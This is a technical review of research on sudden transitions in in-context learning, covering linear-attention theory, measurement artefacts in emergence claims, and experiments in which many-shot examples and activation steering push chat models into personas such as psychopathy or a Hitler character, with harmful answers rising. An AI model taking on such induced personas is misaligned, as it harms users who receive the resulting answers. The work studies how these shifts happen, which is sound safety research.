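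*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (Li, Bai and Huang, 2025) also treats the model as a physical system. Each weight is a spin, and the training data determine how the spins interact. The order parameter is the cosine similarity between the learned weight matrix and the correct one. With 20-dimensional inputs, it rises smoothly with the number of training tasks, which is compatible with a kink in the infinite-size limit.

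Li and colleagues also plot an energy landscape with several minima when there are few training tasks. These minima must come from the plotting method, which reduces 121 dimensions to two, because the energy is a sum of squares plus a positive penalty, and such a function has exactly one minimum. With few tasks, the landscape instead has many nearly flat directions, as their own curvature analysis indicates.

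Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve for the whole course of training. Along each independent direction in weight space, the weight *z* approaches its final value *z\** exponentially:

*z(t) = z\* + (z(0) − z\*) e^(−Λt)*

A direction with a rate Λ of 0.01 takes 100 times as long to train as one with a rate of 1. When there are about as many training prompts as weights, many rates are close to zero, and training along those directions is extremely slow. The training error is a sum of decaying exponentials, so it falls fastest at the start, without the plateau and sudden drop seen in the Markov-chain models. One likely reason is that this model merges two weight matrices into one, which removes the kind of product that delayed the induction circuit in those models.

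### Jumps and kinks in how models learn to attend

Linear attention is easier to analyze, but it can change the type of transition. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (*Phase Transitions in Attention*, 2026) trained single attention layers to output the previous token at every position. A previous-token head, the first part of an induction circuit, does this. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable after training on a given number of sequences, and checked the results with ordinary training.

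With softmax attention, the loss drops abruptly at about 300 training sequences, in a first-order transition. At that point, two attention patterns are equally probable, one weakly focused on the previous token and one strongly, and the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other. With linear attention, the layer first attends evenly to the whole sequence, after a second-order transition. Following a plateau, its attention shifts gradually to the previous token. A theory based on linear attention could therefore fail to predict jumps that occur in ordinary transformers, which use softmax.

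Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, found a transition that depends on the length of the training prompts. His model has *L* layers of linear attention that all share one matrix *A*. Each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples, repeatedly adjusting an estimate of *w* to reduce the error, and *A* sets the size and direction of the steps. For *n* examples stored as the columns of *X*, the average error is

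*E ‖(I − AᵀXXᵀ/n)^L‖²*

Ott proved that, in two dimensions with two layers, the best *A* only scales the steps when training prompts have up to 14 examples. From 15 examples on, it also rotates each step.

Rotation can help when the examples are slightly uneven. Suppose *XXᵀ/n* stretches one direction by 1.2 and the other by 0.8. Without rotation, the first step goes 20% too far in one direction and stops 20% short in the other, and after two steps 4% of the error remains in each. If *A* has a rotating part of about 0.204, the first step also turns the remaining error in each direction toward the other, and the second step removes it completely. However, the same *A* has to work for every prompt, and a rotation that helps on one can hurt on another.

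Ott describes the change at 15 examples as sharp. His exact formula gives a rotating part of only about 0.02 at 15 examples and 0.10 at 20, so it grows from zero, as in a second-order transition. With five dimensions and six layers, his numerical results look more like a jump, from nearly zero to about 0.4 at 10 examples. He also fitted a formula for the critical length:

*n_crit = 6.95 + 0.45d + 12.67 d^1.44 / L^2.43*

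Its typical error is about 1.4 examples and its largest is 5.4. The effect may be confined to this model, because in preliminary checks it disappeared when Ott removed a constraint that sets most of the weights to zero. He also compared BERT with ALBERT, a similar language model whose layers share weights, and found no significant difference in the corresponding part of their attention weights.

All of these transitions involve a new network at each value of the control variable, or the same network at different points in training:

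| Study | Order parameter or measured quantity | Control variable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard and colleagues | Error outside the training range | Range of training tasks | Steep, at about 120° |
| Lu and colleagues | Gap between new and familiar tasks | Training tasks per dimension, κ | Kink at 1 for very long prompts |
| Kim and colleagues | Effective penalty ξ | Training prompts relative to weights, τ | Kink at 1 |
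| Li and colleagues | Similarity to the correct weights | Number of training tasks | Smooth |
| Bai and Huang | Training and test error | Training time | Smooth |
| Lavie and colleagues, softmax | Attention to the previous token | Number of training sequences | Jump at about 300 |
| Lavie and colleagues, linear | Evenly spread attention, then attention to the previous token | Number of training sequences | Kink, then a gradual shift |
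| Ott | Size of the rotating part of *A* | Length of training prompts | Kink at about 15 in the smallest case |

### Longer prompts with fixed weights

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, separates two questions that the α curves combine: the 2023 paper asks how long prompts must be in training, and how long at test time. For the layer that Lu and colleagues studied, the test-time answer is simple. The layer uses the examples only through their average, *h*. A longer prompt leaves the expected value of *h* unchanged and reduces its variance in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of examples. For any fixed weights, the average squared error on independent examples is therefore exactly

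*a + b/ℓ*

with *b* never negative. This curve has no peak, kink or late steep fall. Even a network trained at the infinite peak, τ = 1, would follow it, only with very large values of *a* and *b*.

The length of the training prompts still affects the result. Suppose there is no noise, and the layer was trained on very many tasks and prompts with α = 1. Its error on prompts of other lengths is then 0.25 + 0.25/α, where α is now the test prompt's ratio of examples to dimensions. At α = 10, the error is still 0.275, whereas a layer trained at that length would reach 0.09. The layer learns to scale down its estimates because short prompts are unreliable, and it keeps doing so when the prompt is long.

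Adding layers doesn't create a break either. For a fixed matrix *A*, the error in Ott's model is a smooth function of *n*, a polynomial in 1/*n*. Depth can make the curve steeper, since more layers mean more steps of gradient descent, which bring the model closer to full regression. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, found that when the inputs have the same statistical structure in every prompt, depth improves performance only if context length is limited. If that structure changes from prompt to prompt, depth helps even with unlimited context.

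Full regression does have a kink in prompt length. The formula that Lu and colleagues give for ridge regression can be solved for the error above the noise level:

*e = ½ [1 − α − ρ + √((1 − α − ρ)² + 4ρ)]*

Without noise, *e* falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions, then stays at 0. Noise rounds off the corner:

| Examples per dimension, α | Ridge regression, no noise | Ridge regression, noise variance 0.01 | Ridge regression, noise variance 0.25 | Fixed linear attention trained at α = 1, no noise |
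|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

This kink has the same form as the one Kim and colleagues found in training, with the error in place of ξ, the noise in place of λ, and the number of examples per dimension in place of the number of training prompts per weight. Both kinks occur where the number of equations equals the number of unknowns. The theory therefore locates one context threshold, at ℓ = *d*, but only for a network that performs full regression on nearly noiseless examples.

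Goddard and colleagues' transformers came close to this case. They tested the trained networks on ten-dimensional tasks at different context lengths and compared them with ordinary least squares, which has no penalty and reaches zero error at ten noiseless examples. Networks trained on a wide range of tasks followed the least-squares curve closely, but their error didn't fall exactly to zero after the tenth example. Networks trained on a narrow range did better than least squares on short prompts. The network trained on the narrowest range did worse than least squares on long prompts, even for tasks from its own training range, so it evidently didn't switch to full regression once the prompt contained enough examples.

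Real prompts also contain examples that resemble one another. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculated how much this reduces their value. If the inputs are correlated with one another but not with the final question, ℓ examples are worth only

*ℓ_eff = ℓ (1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)*

independent ones. Here *k₂* is the sum of the squared correlations between all pairs of positions, including each position with itself, divided by ℓ. It equals 1 for independent inputs. If the correlation between two inputs falls as e^(−distance/5), *k₂* is about 5, and 100 examples with little noise are worth about 20. Letey and colleagues trained and tested on equally correlated prompts, but the same factor applies to a fixed linear layer, because correlation increases *b* in the formula above from a multiple of 1 + ρ to the same multiple of *k₂* + ρ. The result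 no longer holds when the correlations extend over a large part of the prompt.

When the final question was also correlated with the examples, the error fell much more for softmax attention than for linear attention. Softmax can concentrate on the examples that best match the question, and the weight it gives one example depends on all the others. The *a* + *b*/ℓ result doesn't apply to networks with softmax attention, so the absence of thresholds in linear attention is weak evidence about ordinary language models.

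## Personas induced by examples, and how steering moves the switching point

Researchers can't calculate a chat model's error exactly, as they can for linear attention, but they can change the model's starting preference and check whether the context threshold moves. Bigelow and colleagues did this with personas in their belief-dynamics study, presented at ICML 2026. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. The effects of examples and steering were almost additive, so a little steering can move the switching point by many examples.

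### Five personas and up to 128 examples

The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has a dataset of 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer is "yes" to half and "no" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

Each prompt contained 0 to 128 questions with the persona's answers, formatted as earlier chat turns, followed by a new question. The researchers recorded the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned to the persona's answer to the new question. They tested 25 numbers of examples, with 100 random sets for each.

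Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that many examples in a prompt can sharply change how a chat model behaves. The persona results show the same pattern. The probability of the persona's answer starts low, climbs steeply and levels off near 100%. Plotted against *N*^(1−α), where α is the discount on later examples, the probability follows the S-shaped curve that the log-odds formula predicts.

If a persona disagrees with the model's usual answer to every yes-or-no question, the model gives the same answers whether it has taken on the persona or only learned to reverse its usual answers. Telling these apart requires other kinds of questions.

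### How a steering vector works

To build a steering vector, the researchers gave the model questions followed by the persona's answer and recorded the activations at the last token. They did the same with the opposite answer, then subtracted one average from the other:

*d = average activation with the persona's answer − average activation with the opposite answer*

Both averages include "yes" and "no" about equally often, so the difference between the two words should largely cancel, leaving the difference between an answer that fits the persona and one that doesn't.

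When the model read a new prompt, Bigelow and colleagues added *m* times this vector to the activations at one layer. A positive *m* pushes the model toward the persona and a negative *m* pushes it away. Steering worked well at only one layer or a few neighboring ones, so they used layer 12 in Llama, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B.

They assume that the model encodes concepts linearly, as directions in activation space. The log-odds of the persona are then a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector *v*, plus a constant *k*:

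*log-odds before steering = w·v + k*

*log-odds after steering = w·(v + md) + k = w·v + k + m(w·d)*

The product *w·d*, which we call *a*, doesn't depend on the prompt, so steering adds *am* to the log-odds of every prompt, however many examples it contains. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives this assumption some support by linking the default assistant persona of language models to a single direction, along which a model can drift during ordinary conversation.

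Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior rather than in the evidence, because *am* stays the same whatever the prompt contains. The algebra alone can't establish this, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would add the same constant. An experiment can test whether steering adds a constant to the log-odds. If steering instead made each example more convincing, its effect on the log-odds would grow with the number of examples.

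### The joint formula and its boundary

The full model has four fitted numbers, *a*, *b*, γ and α:

*log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)*

As before, *b* is the starting log-odds without steering and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The switch comes where the log-odds reach zero:

*N\*(m) = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))*

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 2, *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The exponent is then 2, so the unsteered model switches at 4², or 16 examples. Steering changes this as follows:

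| Steering strength *m* | Starting log-odds | Transition point *N\** | Persona's answer after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | 36 | 12% |
| −0.5 | −5 | 25 | 27% |
| 0 | −4 | 16 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −3 | 9 | 73% |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | 88% |

Even a steering strength of 0.1 moves the transition point from 16 examples to about 14. The same increase moves it by more examples when the switch comes late. At *m* = −3, raising *m* by 0.1 moves the switch from 100 examples to 96.

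On a chart with the number of examples on one axis and steering strength on the other, *N\*(m)* is a line that separates the region where the persona's answer is more likely from the region where the opposite answer is. Bigelow and colleagues call this line a phase boundary, but the probabilities change smoothly across it, and each answer has a 50% probability on the line itself. Steering has the most effect near the boundary. In the made-up example, raising *m* from −0.5 to 0.5 increases the persona's share from 27% to 73% after 16 examples, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% after 100.

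The measured probabilities followed this pattern. Positive steering moved the switch earlier and negative steering delayed it. At a fixed number of examples, the probability rose along an S-shaped curve as *m* increased. This held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Narcissism switched later than the others and responded less to weak steering, perhaps because its statements give the model a weaker signal.

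The researchers also tested traits that the model already tends to show, such as openness. Here *b* is positive, so the formula predicts a switch only if negative steering first pushes the starting log-odds below zero. Predictions were less accurate for these traits, with a correlation of 0.87, perhaps partly because the probabilities vary over a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation.

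### What the correlations measure

For each persona and model, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. They then repeated the fit ten times, each time leaving out two or three neighboring strengths and using the rest to predict the results at those strengths.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities and 0.97 with the measured transition points. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen, and 0.97 and 0.97 for Gemma.

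As in the flipped-label test, the researchers held out only steering strengths, so each fit used data from the same persona and model. Most strengths were 0.1 apart, so a held-out strength usually had close neighbors on both sides. A smooth curve between those neighbors might have predicted the held-out results nearly as well, without any theory of belief. The strongest settings are a harder test because they are farther apart.

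The correlations therefore show that the formula can predict the boundary at one steering strength from measurements at nearby strengths. A new persona or model would need its own values of *a*, *b*, γ and α, and the experiment doesn't test whether these can be predicted in advance.

A correlation is also a poor measure of how large the errors are. If every predicted transition point were twice the true one, the correlation would still be 1. The typical error, counted in examples, would be more useful for predicting where a model will switch. The correlation for probabilities has a further weakness, because many of the averages lie on the plateau near 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit.

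### Where the formula breaks down

At very large steering strengths, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples, so the model was effectively guessing between "yes" and "no". The formula instead predicts that strong enough steering makes the persona's answer certain. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such steering pushes the activations outside the region where the linear assumption holds. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar limit on other behaviors. Stronger steering generally brought out the intended concept more clearly, but past a certain point the models followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently.

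Steering had no clear effect on some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. These models might encode the persona nonlinearly or not represent it at all, or the method might have produced a poor vector. Bigelow and colleagues used only one method for building vectors, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

Another of their results fits poorly with the idea that examples and steering move the model along the same direction. When they rebuilt the psychopathy vector for Llama-3.1-8B from prompts that already contained examples, a single example was enough to change its direction abruptly. When they scaled the vectors to equal length, those built with examples also steered the model less effectively than the original. They have no explanation for this.

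Adding a vector moves activations in a straight line, which may not be the path they would naturally follow. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths by asking Llama-3.1-8B calendar questions and moving its activations from one weekday to another. Moving along a curve fitted to the model's own activations shifted the probability through the days in order. Moving in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. An abrupt change under steering can therefore come from the path taken. A yes-or-no persona test would miss such a detour because it allows no third answer.

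The formula also allows only two hypotheses, the persona and everything else. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied a case with more, having a model read stories and rate each one after every sentence for six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and steering toward one emotion shifted the model's whole path through the story. The number of sentences is a poor measure of evidence here, since one sentence can reverse what the previous ten suggested. The persona experiments avoid this problem because every example supports the same persona.

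### Signs of the persona in the activations

The persona experiments infer the model's beliefs from its answers. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for them in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They built a vector for each of three personas, then gave the model up to 128 statements by one persona. They described the model's layer 6 activation as a weighted mixture of the three vectors. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

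This supports the idea that evidence for a persona builds up inside the model, but it's weak evidence of a threshold. The three weights must add up to 1, and none of them stands for the default assistant, so the measurement can't show the assistant resisting the persona. If the three personas start out equally likely and the log-odds rise by an amount *E*, the correct one has a weight of

*e^E/(e^E + 2)*

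This starts at one third and climbs immediately, without the long initial plateau of a hypothesis that starts much lower. Yan and colleagues haven't yet tested whether steering along their persona vectors changes the model's output.

### Larger models and broader personas

Bigelow and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.1-70B and again obtained a correlation of 0.98. The larger model began to match the personas after only a few examples. A larger model therefore isn't necessarily harder to shift, though one comparison within one model family can't establish a trend.

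Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, prompted models with harmless biographical details about Adolf Hitler instead of yes-or-no answers, then asked unrelated questions. As the number of details grew, Llama 3.3 70B took on the persona along an S-shaped curve that the belief-dynamics formula fitted well, and its answers to the unrelated questions became more harmful over the same range. The prompt contained no answers to questions of that kind, so this goes beyond reversing a usual answer. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Next 80B showed similar curves, while GPT-OSS 120B was more resistant.

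Sets of facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a coherent character that the model already knows from training. In terms of the formula, evidence can't cause a switch if there is no suitable hypothesis for it to support.

They also tested the idea of a shifted prior by changing the model's weights. They trained GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts for up to five passes, then filled its prompt with answers that fit an ordinary AI assistant. After two passes, the model claimed the persona 71% of the time, and these answers undid 68% of the loss in its alignment score. After five passes, it claimed the persona 99% of the time, and the answers undid only 14% of the loss. These starting rates are about 0.9 and 4.6 in log-odds, so it makes sense that the second was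 much harder to reverse.

After one or two passes of training, the first few contrary answers made the persona more likely, although under the formula they should only make it less likely. The researchers think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and triggered the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it. An example's format can therefore be evidence too. In another test, they mixed facts about the persona with facts about an ordinary assistant and put formatting tags around one kind. The persona then appeared mainly when the question had matching tags. A single total of the evidence in the prompt can't describe that behavior, because the same examples led to different answers depending on the question's formatting.

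In a follow-up, Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models. Adoption again followed S-shaped curves and passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a much slower rise with a broader set of personas. They gave Llama 3.3 70B facts about ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Thucydides, and five generic characters, such as a Renaissance advisor. They then asked about its name, birthplace, era and occupation:

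| Biographical facts in the prompt | Answers that fit the persona, average of 15 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 15.2% |
| 10 | 25.1% |
| 15 | 37.3% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% |

Few individual personas were close to this average. Fitting the log-odds formula to it would put the transition point near 30 facts. But adoption reached 80% to 100% for more famous characters, so it must have passed 50% before the last measurement, while it stayed at zero for more obscure ones.

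Bigelow and colleagues avoided this mixture by fitting each persona separately, but they still averaged over 100 sets of examples, which can smooth out abrupt switches in single conversations. They acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than individual results, and compare this with people, whose individual judgments can be erratic even when their average is close to optimal.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a model that adopts a persona comes to represent the persona's beliefs as true. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations, then applied it to false statements the historical person would have believed and false statements the person would have rejected. If the model took on the person's beliefs, the classifier should start to rate the first kind as true. After 32 facts, the scores at layer 30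 had fallen for both kinds, by 0.50 for the statements the person would have believed and by 1.38 for the others. The persona thus affected the activations, but the classifier did not start to rate its false beliefs as true. Berczi and colleagues likewise describe personas induced by examples as largely role-play, since the models often recognize the prompt as a cue to play someone. The "belief" in the log-odds formula is therefore best understood as the model's estimate of which character should be answering.

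## Whether the jumps are real or produced by measurement

The dispute over whether sudden changes in language models are real began with model size. Researchers had reported emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and these seemed to appear unpredictably. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Their objection applies only partly to context size, but logarithmic axes, fitted breakpoints and averages can mislead there too.

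### How scoring can create a jump

The argument starts from the loss on each token, which falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of the correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly as well. Many tests, however, give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has *L* tokens and each is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

*score = p^L*

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

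| Chance that each token is right, *p* | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right, *p*^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score barely moves until *p* reaches about 0.7, then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model with *p* = 0.6 has a 55% chance of getting none of them right, so it may seem to lack an ability it partly has.

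Multiple-choice tests can also produce a jump. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a failure into a success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a smoothly changing score crosses a fixed cutoff. The average score on the whole test jumps only if most questions cross the cutoff at about the same model size. Otherwise, it rises gradually.

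Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also created a jump in image networks by counting only the pictures a network reconstructed with an error below some cutoff.

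"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, but not that emergent abilities never occur. All-or-nothing scoring can also be appropriate, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pretraining loss. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The probability of the correct option, a continuous score, did the same. This looks more like a kink than a jump, because performance rises gradually once the loss is below the threshold.

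A third score, the Brier score, improved even before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. Du and colleagues point out that a lower Brier score doesn't always mean better answers. For example, a model that gives 100% probability to one of four options at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores better only because it is less overconfident. The choice of score can therefore also produce a smooth curve.

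Whether a jump counts as sudden also depends on how suddenness is measured. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the total change by the typical change between neighboring model sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that four successive models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5 on this measure, which is below the cutoff for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

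Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can also come from variation between random seeds. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that generalized well and one that generalized poorly. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from the lower cluster to the upper one. A researcher who trains only one model per size can therefore see a jump when the model at the next size happens to land in the upper cluster.

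The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. They also reset part of a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, retrained it 80 times, and again found two clusters. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) likewise reports two outcomes among about 250 training runs near a threshold in the variety of training data.

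Continuous measures can also change abruptly during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several did so at the same time, including the length of the words a model produced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported transitions but not all. None of this evidence concerns a fixed model reading a longer prompt, but it suggests checking whether a jump in that setting also appears in continuous measures.

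### Which context scores are open to the objection

Rule-following accuracy in graph tracing is the probability the model assigns to a valid next word. It covers a single token and has no cutoff, so neither version of the scoring argument applies. The persona experiments and the coin-flip judgment task also use the probability of a single answer.

The coin-flip generation task is more exposed, because its score is the probability of six flips in a row that all continue the pattern. Suppose that a model is equally divided between a fair coin and a heads-tails-tails pattern, and so gives the next flip in the pattern a probability of 75%. If each later flip had the same chance independently, the score would be 0.75^6, or about 18%. But a listener who believes in the pattern with probability *B* gives all such continuations a combined probability of

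*B + 3(1 − B)/64*

which is 52% when *B* is one half. This score rises in a straight line with *B*, so it doesn't exaggerate the switch. The flips aren't independent for such a listener, because each match makes the next one more likely. Scoring six flips together therefore sharpens the curve only to the extent that the model's errors are independent.

A weaker version of the objection applies to any jump in probability. In the simplest account of the coin-flip switch, a plot of log-odds would be a straight line with no threshold. The threshold is still a real feature of the model's behavior, because its answers depend on its probabilities, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model changed suddenly.

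### Logarithmic and stretched axes

Park and colleagues plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the context size. On such an axis, each doubling of the context takes up the same width, and this can make a curve seem to start late. Their baseline for a copier that needs one earlier sighting of a word shows the effect. For a 25-word graph, it gives:

| Words of context | Accuracy | Gain since the previous row | Gain per extra word |
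|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | | |
| 2 | 7.8% | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 4 | 15.1% | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 8 | 27.9% | 12.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 16 | 48.0% | 20.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 32 | 72.9% | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 64 | 92.7% | 19.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 128 | 99.5% | 6.8 points | 0.1 points |

The apparent onset at around 8 words comes entirely from plotting the curve on a logarithmic axis, where it rises slowly at first and is steepest at around 25 words. The same curve is steepest at the first word on an ordinary axis and flattens from there.

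Llama's curve differs from this baseline, but the axis still affects how it looks. In the two-line fit, accuracy grows by about *s₁*/*N* per word before the breakpoint and *s₂*/*N* after it. Growth speeds up at the breakpoint on either axis. But for the 16-word grid, where the breakpoint is at about 26 words, accuracy grows faster just after the breakpoint than at the first word only if *s₂* is more than 26 times *s₁*. That would be true if the first phase were nearly flat, but not if it were only moderately slow.

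The persona curves have a similar problem. Bigelow and colleagues plotted them against *N*^(1−α), with an exponent α that they had fitted to the data. In the made-up persona example from the previous section, the unsteered log-odds are −4 + √*N*:

| Examples, *N* | √*N* | Persona's answer | Gain per extra example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | 1 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 2 | 11.9% | 2.4 points |
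| 9 | 3 | 26.9% | 3.0 points |
| 16 | 4 | 50.0% | 3.3 points |
| 25 | 5 | 73.1% | 2.6 points |
| 36 | 6 | 88.1% | 1.4 points |

This curve is clearly S-shaped when plotted against √*N*, but it is close to a straight line up to 25 examples when plotted against *N*, the number of examples, with no real threshold. A persona that starts at a much lower probability does have a long plateau when plotted against *N*. Both cases look S-shaped against √*N*, so results should also be plotted against *N* to distinguish them.

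### Breakpoints in smooth curves

A close fit by two joined lines isn't evidence of a kink, because two joined lines also closely fit the one-sighting baseline, whose formula has no kink. On a logarithmic axis, the best fit to the baseline's values at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 words has a breakpoint at 6 words and accounts for 99.8% of the variance. Without the two longest contexts, the breakpoint moves to about 3 words.

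A real kink should stay at the same context size when the range of sizes tested changes. The data should also follow the two lines all the way to the corner where they meet, whereas a smooth upward bend would lie above them there. The most direct check is to fit a smooth S-curve to some of the context sizes and compare how well it and the two lines predict the rest. Park and colleagues instead compared their data with the perfect-copier baselines, which have no parameters to fit.

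Their wording leaves it unclear what kind of change they found. Besides the "second-order" transition and the "discontinuous" change mentioned earlier, one caption describes a model that "continuously develops" its representations. A curve can have a kink and still be continuous, but it can't be both continuous and discontinuous at the same point. The fit couldn't show a jump in any case, because it uses two lines that are constrained to meet.

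### Jumps hidden by averages

Averaging usually makes abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose accuracy on each prompt jumps from 20% to 90%, but the length at which it jumps is spread evenly across prompts between 50 and 350 tokens. Average accuracy then rises in a straight line over those 300 tokens. Psychologists face the same problem with learning curves, because when animals learn abruptly but on different days, the group's average rises gradually.

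Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found that a model's average loss fell smoothly during training while its loss fell abruptly for particular groups of examples and along particular directions in weight space. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, splitting the loss by example revealed when the model learned each digit position. Splitting it by direction as well revealed when the model learned to carry.

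The same approach would work for context size, with prompts in place of training examples. In the made-up case above, the average accuracy at 200 tokens is 55%, but half the prompts are at 20% and the other half at 90%. If accuracy rose gradually in every prompt, all the prompts would be near 55%. A histogram of each prompt's accuracy at the halfway point would show whether accuracy jumps or rises gradually, much as the histograms of Zhao and colleagues separated successful models from failed ones.

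Graph tracing needs more care because accuracy in a single walk also depends on the current word. After 26 words, some of the sixteen will have appeared several times and others perhaps not at all, so accuracy will vary from word to word even if the model just copies. The smooth one-sighting baseline is an average of jumps, since a copying model's accuracy on each word jumps from 0 to 100% when that word first appears. To remove the variation between words, an experimenter could stop a walk at a given length and test the model on each of the sixteen words.

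### Whether the change sharpens with size

A finite system has no true discontinuity, so the practical test is whether the change becomes sharper as the system grows. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, warns that there are many subtleties in using plots of finite systems to show a transition, and that researchers have struggled to find agreed measures that show clear discontinuities in language models.

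For graph tracing, the natural size is the number of words, *n*. The one-sighting baseline fails the test because it rises from 10% to 90% between about 0.1*n* and 2.3*n* words of context, a ratio of about 22 for any graph size. On a logarithmic axis, a larger graph shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. The later breakpoints that Park and colleagues found on larger graphs are therefore compatible with an ordinary smooth curve. A second slope, *s₂*, that increases with the size of the graph would be better evidence of a real jump.

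Park and colleagues suggest that their breakpoint resembles a second-order transition in which scattered links join into one large connected network. They call the analogy loose because their graphs are small, and say testing it would require graphs whose sizes differ by at least a factor of 100.

Sharpening is weaker evidence when the score is all-or-nothing. One example is the chance that a random list of words includes every word of the graph. Raising this chance from 10% to 90% requires a context about 2.3 times as long for a graph of 16 words, but only 1.6 times as long for one of 361 words. The score sharpens because success requires more separate events as the graph grows, which is Schaeffer and colleagues' *p^L* with a growing *L*.

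The belief formula used for the personas does pass the test if the strength of the model's initial resistance takes the place of size. In the example above, reaching 90% takes about 12 times as many examples as reaching 10%. This ratio falls to 4.6 if steering lowers the starting log-odds from −4 to −6, and to 2.4 if it lowers them to −10. Steering can therefore be used to run a finite-size test on a single model. Bigelow and colleagues already have curves for many steering strengths, and their formula fits them well, which suggests that the real curves sharpen too. Measuring the ratio directly would confirm this.

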